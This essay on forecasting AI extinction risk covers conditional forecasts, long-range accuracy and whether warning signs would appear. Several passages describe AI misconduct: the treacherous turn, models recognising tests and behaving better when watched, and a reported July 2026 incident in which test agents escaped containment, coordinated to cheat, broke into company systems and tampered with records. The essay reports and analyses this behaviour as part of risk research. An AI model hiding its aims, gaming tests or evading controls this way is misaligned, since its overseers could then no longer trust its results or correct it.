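The estimates people give after more thought are not necessarily better. Working through combinations of outcomes may remind someone of a route to extinction they had overlooked, but it may also make an unlikely story feel more likely. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports experiments in which people predicted the results of games, and found that asking for details can make some of their predictions worse. The researchers could check those predictions against the results, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

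### Conditional forecasts with known answers

One of the few tests of conditional forecasts used the 2020 US presidential election. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect forecasts of what five American statistics would be if Donald Trump won and if he didn't. An Open Philanthropy employee scored them against the 2022 figures in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*.

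Two of the five forecasts, for share prices and economic output, did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the permitted values. The other three did worse. For example, forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 Covid deaths, but there were 750,000.

The forecasts usually differed little between a Trump win and a Trump loss, and where they did differ, the errors were larger than the differences. Forecasters expected the United States to rank about 20th in the World Happiness Report if Trump won and 18th if he lost. It ranked 15th, and the error was more than twice the predicted effect of the election. For Covid deaths, the error was about thirteen times the predicted effect. The employee concluded that such differences are probably noise.

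That conclusion may be too harsh. If forecasters underestimated the pandemic by the same amount under both presidents, the errors would cancel, and the difference between the forecasts could be right. In the same way, a person could misjudge the level of extinction risk and still be right that some event would double it. But nobody can check from one election whether the errors cancelled, because only one of the two suppositions came true.

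Games are easier to study because people play them repeatedly. The institute ran a version of its conditional trees experiment on baseball, where researchers would soon know the outcomes of many games. This experiment would be the most direct test of whether the method produces accurate numbers, but the institute doesn't appear to have published the results.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Estimates of extinction by 2100 also require people to forecast several decades ahead, and past predictions give little evidence of whether they can. *How feasible is long range forecasting* looked at earlier attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to score, and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Open Philanthropy, which published the study, adds that even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if governments stop measuring what it predicted.

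The main exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the idea of superforecasters, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. Some participants were specialists in these subjects, and the rest were highly educated generalists. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

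The table shows the results at 25 years. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 if the change occurred and 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts would score 0, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Average probability for changes that happened | Average probability for changes that did not | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
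| New nuclear powers: specialists | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers: others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| New nuclear powers: giving every country the true average rate | 12% | 12% | 0.10 |
| Borders and secessions: specialists | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders and secessions: others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders and secessions: giving every case the true average rate | 23% | 23% | 0.17 |

These results are impressive, particularly for the nuclear specialists, who spent only about a minute on each country. They beat a rule that used the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, but both groups did slightly better than a rule based on the average rate.

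Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their results. They deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The number of independent tests was also small. The five new nuclear powers in the 25-year results were only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because the last two were each counted in both the 1988 and 1997 forecasts.

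The study provides no evidence about probabilities below 1%. Participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. On this scale, the worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament, 3% and 0.38%, would both have been recorded as zero. Tetlock and colleagues now recommend asking first whether an event will ever happen, and then by what date it becomes 25%, 50% or 75% likely, so that nobody has to choose between 0 and 10%.

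Participants also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more gave lower probabilities for 10 and 25 years than this formula implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, though Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

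The forecast most like an extinction forecast was about nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same chance for the next hundred years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group scored better doesn't help us choose between those two forecasts. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse.

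To estimate how far ahead forecasting might work, the researchers fitted a curve to the growth of the errors and extended it. On that projection, border forecasts would become no better than always saying 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that at 100 years. Forecasters in the 2023 studies were looking 77 years ahead. They were also giving conditional forecasts, which the 25-year study didn't test.

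### When people picture different worlds

Even someone with excellent long-range judgment has to imagine how a condition came about to answer a question that depends on it, and two people may imagine this very differently. For example, some people asked about a world without aligned AGI in 2070 may have imagined dangerous AGI, while others imagined no AGI at all. Averaging their answers would then mix forecasts about different kinds of world.

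*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a version of Molly's essay on work with Rajashree Agrawal, traces the problem to people's "primitives", the basic concepts they think with. A safety researcher might divide possible futures by whether AI systems are aligned. Someone who regards alignment as ordinary engineering could still give a probability of extinction if alignment fails, but their answer may tell the researcher very little because the question doesn't fit how they think about the future. Using another person's concepts is also hard, as the experts' stand-ins showed when they guessed poorly in the trees study.

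Molly replies that the exercise is meant to find these differences. She would have people draw their own trees, rather than giving everyone the same one, and then put probabilities on each other's trees. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events tend to happen together.

Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving another ten years, and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving, and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both put the probability that it survives and gets the weapons at 18%, so anyone who saw only that number would think they agreed. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each forecaster would have been right about one part and badly wrong about the other. If they had compared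 their reasoning in 1997, each might have corrected the other.

This seems to answer the objection well if the goal is to understand a disagreement. The objection still applies to the group averages, though, and two people who understand each other's trees perfectly can both have the wrong numbers.

Molly and Agrawal tested part of their approach at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half of the participants in a session wrote nearer-term questions to help answer a long-run one, and the other half judged how informative the questions were. The judges also rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which questions were the AI's, and on average they found the AI's more informative. The test was very small, and it measured only what the judges expected to learn from the questions.

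### AI forecasters

AI systems have since become very good at ordinary forecasting questions too. A July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they had become as accurate as superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. Hindustan Times reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

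The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, although good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

When the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question means. Researchers there expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. In 2026 they thought AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at answering conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test to measure the gap.

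An AI forecaster told to assume that people who expect very fast AI progress are right tends to raise all its AI-related estimates, without working out what that view would imply for each question. A conditional estimate of extinction risk produced this way would go up whether or not the condition had anything to do with extinction.

Some of the human errors are easier to prevent in AI systems. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a product that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition in a single process, so that the two answers stay consistent. This should prevent contradictions like the one on Metaculus, but the forecasts could still be inaccurate.

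AI systems could also answer far more questions than a person would tolerate, which might help to separate causes from symptoms. To find out whether fast AI progress is itself dangerous, a researcher could ask for the risk under fast and slow progress while keeping regulation, competition between companies and other conditions the same. Forecasting the risk under every combination of ten such conditions is impractical for people but would take an AI fairly little computation. The method still depends on including every condition that matters and on the AI estimating the risk well under each combination.

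The institute is testing this kind of reasoning with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play it many times from the same point to see how often each outcome follows with and without the change, which nobody could do with the 2020 election. Real history is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to conditional ones, and then to forecasts about causes.

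Researchers may also be able to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades. Developers already test AI forecasters by giving them snapshots of old information and asking about events that have since happened. Testing forecasts over 25 or 50 years would require an AI that had learned nothing about the later period, even in training. Such an AI could forecast thousands of outcomes, enough to begin checking small probabilities, though none of those outcomes would be human extinction.

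## Can warning signs mislead, or fail to appear?

Even an accurate conditional forecast is useful only if a growing danger produces events that people can recognise in time, and it may not. A dangerous AI might give no sign, or developers might remove the sign without removing the danger. People might also lose control so slowly that no single event marks the loss. If a sign does appear, it might frighten people into making AI safer.

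### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) cites an experiment in which students sat in a room that filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those in groups often sat still because they didn't want to look foolish. People readily leave when a fire alarm rings, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, because leaving then doesn't look foolish. Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no fire alarm, meaning no event that everyone has agreed to treat as the signal that it is near.

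*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, a milestone that people would widely accept as proof that AGI is coming soon, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. People once proposed chess, Go, driving and the creation of art as such milestones, but AI has reached them without general agreement that AGI was close.

The essay's claim is mostly about how people respond to warning signs, and there could be plenty of those signs. Writing down conditional estimates in advance partly addresses this problem, because someone who has written "I would go from 1% to 3%" has already decided what the event would mean. But it settles the meaning only for that person. In the 2023 debate, Blake and Yael wrote down their estimates for the same evaluation result and still gave it very different meanings.

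More troubling, warning signs might never appear. Suppose an AI has goals that people would reject, and can work out that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew. It then has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called this a treacherous turn. If he is right, people would see good behaviour from both a safe AI and a very dangerous one.

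An invented example shows how little a quiet period would then tell us. Frank puts the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%. He thinks half of that risk comes from clumsy systems, which would have an 80% chance of causing an alarming incident in any five-year period. The other half comes from systems that hide their aims. In those futures an incident is only as likely as it is in a safe one, 20%. Out of 1,000 futures, these are the ones that remain if nothing alarming happens:

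| | Extinction, clumsy AI | Extinction, hidden aims | No extinction | Frank's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 900 | 10% |
| After five quiet years | 10 | 40 | 720 | 6.5% |
| After ten quiet years | 2 | 32 | 576 | 5.6% |

The first quiet period lowers Frank's estimate by 3.5 percentage points, and the next lowers it by less than one. Quiet periods alone can't bring it below about 5.3%, because they don't help him tell a hidden danger from safety. (This ignores that less time remains for a catastrophe as 2100 approaches.) After ten quiet years, almost all of the risk he still estimates comes from hidden danger.

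The usual reply is that smaller failures should come first. Only a very capable AI could hide its aims from everyone and then defeat humanity, and developers will probably build many that try and fail before they build one that can succeed. There would be no warning at all only if every weaker system, in every company, held back or went unnoticed.

Some of the people most worried about AI now think the warning signs have appeared. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave a series of lectures in November 2026, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said the world had seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. He is worried about an AI takeover, which he thinks many people might not survive.

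Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, however, finds little evidence that the AI systems in these incidents acted of their own volition, and notes that people who debunk such stories usually blame poor programming or lax security. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that people would disagree about whether apparent warning signs meant real danger.

The median expert on the 2026 panel thought a major AI disaster 62% likely by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the disaster would happen if it did occur, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031 and an even chance that it would be by 2035. Multiplying these chances by 62% gives roughly a 16% chance of a disaster by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035. The typical expert therefore already expects 2030 to pass without a major AI disaster, so their estimates should hardly change if it does.

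The forecasters most often imagined cyberattacks, or AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure. An error in power grid software could kill 50 people without showing whether a more capable AI would try to take over. Smaller failures may well come first but be the wrong kind to reveal the hidden half of Frank's risk.

### When a warning makes people safer

Any warning shot can raise an estimate of extinction risk by showing that AI is dangerous, and lower it by frightening people into acting. Will Aldred made this point about the administrative disempowerment question. Some of the 2026 panel expected warning shots to prompt action.

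Suppose Grace thinks that if no warning shot comes by 2035, there is a 12% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and a 25% chance that hard-to-control AI kills everyone. Her estimate of the extinction risk would then be 12% × 25%, or 3%. A warning shot would raise the 12% to 40%. If nobody reacted, her estimate would be 40% × 25%, or 10%. If governments reacted strongly enough to cut the 25% to 5%, it would be 40% × 5%, or 2%, which is lower than if no warning shot had come.

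Grace may also be unsure how governments would react. If she is seven-eighths confident of a strong reaction, her average estimate after a warning shot is 3%, the same as it would be without one. In a survey she would report a relative risk of 1, and the researchers would score the event as uninformative to her. But she would learn a lot from seeing both the warning and the reaction. Most relative risks in *Conditional Trees* were close to 1. Some may come from people like Grace rather than people who thought the event irrelevant, but we can't tell which from the answers.

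This is a good reason to include the reaction in the question. The indicator that superforecasters found most informative did this by combining a million deaths with an ineffectual response. The combination makes a "yes" much easier to interpret but helps little with a "no", because the question McCaslin and colleagues wrote would resolve "no" both if AI had never caused such a disaster and if it had killed a million people and the world had then responded well. Asking about the disaster and the response separately would distinguish these cases.

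Responses to warning signs are hard to grade. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) adds that OpenAI told members of Congress it was developing ways to shut its models down automatically. In August the company said it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist said monitoring was getting harder. One judge could call this a serious response and another a brief delay. Cotra welcomes companies slowing down voluntarily but doubts it will be enough without industry-wide standards.

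Government action is just as ambiguous. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would suggest both that AI had become dangerous and that governments were willing to act. Panellists who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a later one argued that such voluntary restraint takes the place of government action.

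How much weight to give people's reaction to a warning depends on how much one thinks they can still do to reduce the risk. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because people won't build it that way, but he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high under realistic policies. On his view, a warning that prompted only ordinary regulation would leave most of the risk.

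### Removing the sign and keeping the danger

When an indicator is only a symptom of danger, like Clara's test, developers under pressure to remove the symptom may do so without fixing the cause.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports a simple example that Anthropic gave in November 2026. If a safety test counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide, a model that always refuses will get an excellent score but fail every person in crisis who asks it for help. More worryingly, Christiano describes how a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

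Training AI models on problems similar to those in a safety test can make the test results misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one model in five is misaligned. A new test catches 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly fails 10% of the aligned ones, so 76% of all models pass, and a model that passes has only a 5% chance of being misaligned. Developers then train their models on similar problems, after which 80% of misaligned models and 98% of aligned ones pass. The overall pass rate rises to 94%, which looks like progress, but one model in five is still misaligned, and a model that passes now has a 17% chance of being misaligned.

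Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has happened with real models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the company built after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The test checks whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. The previous model did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a model could pass many of the company's published safety tests without being aligned. OpenAI later added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

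Published thresholds have a related weakness, because the company that has to act when a threshold is crossed often decides whether its own models have crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for this kind of automation among the changes since the previous report.

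None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, and they sometimes announce that they have crossed one, as OpenAI did in November when it said GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But the answer to "Will the company say by 2030 that its models have crossed its threshold?" depends on the company's wording and judgement as well as on its models. The question would be a better indicator if an outside judge decided the answer, using criteria that nobody could change after the question opened.

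### Would alignment tests show the danger rising?

Long-run forecasts can depend on alignment tests. For example, the worried experts' top question in *Conditional Trees*, about the lack of an aligned AGI in 2070, depends partly on them. If a misaligned AGI did well on the best tests of the day and convinced the safety researchers, the question would resolve as "no", and the experts would become less worried when they should become more worried.

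AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an early case from 2025, in which the model openly showed that it recognised a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal representations of a situation being fake or suspicious. In some cases it misbehaved more, but overall it was still at least as well aligned as earlier models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

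Later models made the results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra and found that it recognised tests more often. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but we would also expect similar scores if alignment hadn't changed.

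OpenAI has some evidence that recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In one of its studies, models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

This suggests that the tests are better at ranking models than at measuring how safe any of them is. To judge whether danger is rising, a forecaster has to compare one generation of models with the next, but newer models also recognize tests more often. The study also concerned common failures, such as ignoring a warning, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that some of the most serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. It now has AI agents search for these failures by changing tasks and trying again.

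METR's review of Anthropic's safety case is the most direct outside evidence on whether a company would notice the danger growing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that Anthropic had shown them to be aligned or well guarded. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

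If a company would probably report "low risk" whether the risk was low or somewhat higher, its report should barely change anyone's estimate. Reassurance based on what AI can't yet do will stop being valid as AI improves, even if the models behave well in tests. METR said in November that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

The tests can still serve as alarms. According to ITmedia's Japanese-language account of the risk report (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, partly because of what its models did in controlled tests. When a model has reason to think someone is watching, misbehavior is more informative than good behavior. Forecasters could therefore reasonably raise their risk estimates a fair amount after a serious failure and lower them only slightly after a pass, though a failure can also mislead if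 the model thought the test was a game.

### Losing influence a little at a time

All of these indicators depend on a distinct event occurring at some point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives people some influence over them. That influence weakens as AI takes on more of these roles. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it, since a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI.

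This claim is about existential catastrophe, and extinction would require something more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. It also describes how many smaller disruptions can weaken a society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. In that case there is a discrete event, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

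The administrative disempowerment indicator could easily miss such a decline. It would register AI systems stopping 5% of adults from voting, but not a country where everyone still votes but the result matters less with each election.

Still, a gradual change can have a good indicator, as climate change does in the temperature for 2040. A similar indicator for human disempowerment could be the share of national income that goes to people as pay for work in 2040. If that share fell from 60% by one percentage point a year, no single year would cause alarm, but the drop to 45% after fifteen years would be hard to miss. However, there is no agreed measure of human influence. A falling share of pay might mean that people have lost control of the economy, or that they own the machines and live comfortably on the income from them.

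Critics also doubt that the decline would be so smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and riot for some time, and they might interrupt the progress. If they did, the conflict would be a visible and perhaps effective warning. The gradual scenario is most dangerous if people stay comfortable enough not to object while they still can.

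The 2026 panel forecast one relevant measure, the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies, as classified by the Economist Intelligence Unit. There are two now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040 when not asked to assume a particular pace of AI progress. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that there will be at least four. Those who forecast higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The index behind this classification also scores each country, so a slow decline would be visible before any country changed category. But a falling score would mostly show people losing power to their governments, and a country whose government had handed its decisions to AI might keep the same score.

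## Have the named events happened, and did estimates move?

The people surveyed in 2023 named indicators that we can now compare with events. By December 2026, a deceptive AI system had probably appeared, and it was debatable whether a power-seeking system had been shut down. Published estimates of long-run risk had mostly changed little, but the surveys behind them all came before the most relevant event, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

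### Seven indicators and their criteria

The first six indicators in the table come from the 75 questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, and the last comes from the 2023 debate between worried and sceptical forecasters. "Undecided" means that the deadline has not passed and that someone would have to make a count or a ruling to settle the answer.

| Indicator and deadline | What would count as a yes | Status in December 2026 |
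|---|---|---|
| AI helping to build AI (2026) | Two of these three: AI alone writes three review articles in journals of above-median impact; AI alone writes three apps in commercial use; over 70% of the most cited mechanical engineering authors agree that they couldn't do their current research without AI | Undecided, with less than four weeks left |
| Autonomous purchasing (2030) | One executive of a large company reports that AI does 40% of its purchasing, or AI does 10% on average across the S&P 500, or AI buying products reach a million users or $10 billion in revenue | Undecided |
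| Deep learning revenue (2030) | Revenue at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 | Cannot be a yes before 2030 |
| Deceptive AI (2030) | An inquiry, an expert panel or a leading lab's own report finds deception by a leading lab's AI | Probably met |
| Shutdown after power-seeking (2050) | Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI after it does something like hacking | Disputed |
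| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | AI systems shut a large share of a country's people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | Undecided |
| Autonomous abilities (2030) | METR or a similar evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Not met by the July incident |

### The break-in of July 2026

The technical report accompanying OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested how good its models were at cyberattacks. OpenAI ran the models in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased research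 model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately. Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) gives some of their findings. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack to try to get the answers. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

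The deceptive-AI indicator can be met in three ways. One requires an unintended action by a leading lab's system, an inquiry into it, and a finding that the system deceived or may have deceived its developers. Even passive concealment counts as deception. OpenAI calls the actions unintended, and its technical report is clearly an inquiry. The finding of deception is less certain, because the company explains the behaviour as a by-product of trying to solve the test and discusses it as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. But an agent that steals the answers is misleading whoever reads its score. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also described the agents as tampering with records to get good marks. A strict judge might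 still want the inquiry itself to use the word "deception", but the criterion requires only a finding that the system may have deceived its developers.

An even easier way to meet the indicator is for a leading lab to report publicly that one of its best systems behaved deceptively. The wording doesn't exclude behaviour in a test. OpenAI came close to making such a report in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed the newspaper's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. If OpenAI itself said the model was more deceptive, the indicator would be met without any argument about July.

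The expert who suggested this indicator was worried about a more alarming event, a system acting deceptively after deployment. The final question also covers systems still in the laboratory. It can therefore resolve yes even though the event the expert feared hasn't happened, and a respondent who pictured a deployed system could fairly decline to make the full update.

The behaviour in the power-seeking indicator has plainly occurred, because hacking is on its list of behaviours and a leading lab's research model almost certainly cost more than the required $5 million. It is less clear whether the shutdown has occurred, because the criterion ("disable or destroy") doesn't specify whether ending a test, cutting off a model's access or deleting the model is enough. OpenAI's published plan is mostly about better security, monitoring and alignment training, which would let it keep building such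 models more safely. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't establish that it was shut down either, since a company can keep running a model it decides not to release.

To meet the indicator from the 2023 debate, an evaluator would have to find all three abilities, so an incident alone isn't enough. The July agents escaped from their test environment and, according to Christiano and Wiblin's summary, took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't aim to take over fully or treat humans as obstacles. The episode shows part of what the indicator requires. In October, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough, which also suggests that METR would not yet have found all three abilities.

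People who agree about what happened in July still disagree about what it means. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI has wrongly treated the problem as mostly prosaic. He also objects that the company's report, unlike METR's, includes almost none of the models' own reasoning. That reasoning is probably the best evidence of whether the agents meant to hide what they were doing.

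### When the answer depends on the wording

The first of the trees questions to fall due was meant to cover AI helping to build AI, but none of its three written conditions measures AI research. They concern review articles, commercial apps and mechanical engineers. The expert had in mind AI systems that help to develop AI or use AI tools to extend their own abilities. In that sense the event has happened, since METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's contribution.

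The word "solely" could also decide the result, because an app would fail if a person had written any of it, and it is hard to check that nobody did. Someone would have to survey mechanical engineers to check the condition about them. Even a clear yes would be of limited use, because this question was eliminated in screening. Neither group rated it carefully, so there is no published figure for how much it should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

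Of the next four questions, which are labelled 2027, two have criteria that run until 2030. The other two do end in 2027, and concern a great advance in alignment and one in understanding what goes on inside large models. If neither advance happens by then, people who had expected them should become more worried.

The purchasing indicator will probably be among the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only a statement by one executive at a company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the question's background note, 1,922 listed companies had sales of at least $1 billion in 2013, so many executives could make the claim, and some might do so to impress investors. The experts rated this the second most informative event for 2030, but they may have imagined AI systems with real economic independence rather than software that reorders routine supplies.

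Something similar could happen with administrative disempowerment. To help forecasters, its writers noted that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime, equal to about 1.2% of the country's population. One of the thresholds is 1%. The freezes would have counted only if AI systems had made them, they had lasted a year, and each had shut a different person out of a substantial part of their money. But the example shows that fraud-detection software could one day trigger the indicator without anything happening that most people would see as a step towards extinction. Other thresholds are much further from past experience. For travel, AI would have to restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, whereas the writers' example, the American No Fly List, had 81,000 names in 2016.

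The revenue question can resolve early only as no, because its condition covers every two-year period from 2023 to 2030 and growth that falls short in any one of them fails it. To meet the condition, revenue must grow at least eightfold between 2023 and 2029. Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $100 billion by July 2026, which suggests that growth has been fast enough so far. However, the question relies on four market research firms, which may define "deep learning" differently, and it resolves yes if any one firm's figures meet the condition.

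### Asking forecasters again

In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues again asked seven of their eight superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates since July 2023, and the other five hadn't changed theirs.

Two of the seven people quadrupled their estimates in about eight months, which is more than it seems. Carlsmith's limit implies that nobody should think there is more than a one in four chance that their estimate will ever quadruple. Even if all seven had given themselves the full one in four, we would expect only one or two of them to quadruple their estimates over their whole lives. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because seven people who read the same news are more like one case than seven independent ones. But it suggests that these estimates are less settled than a figure such as 0.1% makes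 them look.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger repeated survey of its expert panel, though not about extinction. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 for experts (from 7.86 to 8.06), by 0.39 for superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89), and by only 0.07 for the public.

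Some individual answers changed more than the averages did, in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. Over nine months, the superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

The scale measures importance rather than harm, so none of this is a rise in estimated risk. Someone could move from level 7 to level 9 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

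Two surveys allow a rough comparison of risk estimates over a longer period. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2.13%. In May and June 2026, the panel's median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined the same way, at 2.4%. The two groups weren't all the same people, but the small difference is striking because AI had progressed much faster over those four years than superforecasters expected. The experts' median was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026, but the researchers recruited the two groups of experts in very different ways, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried.

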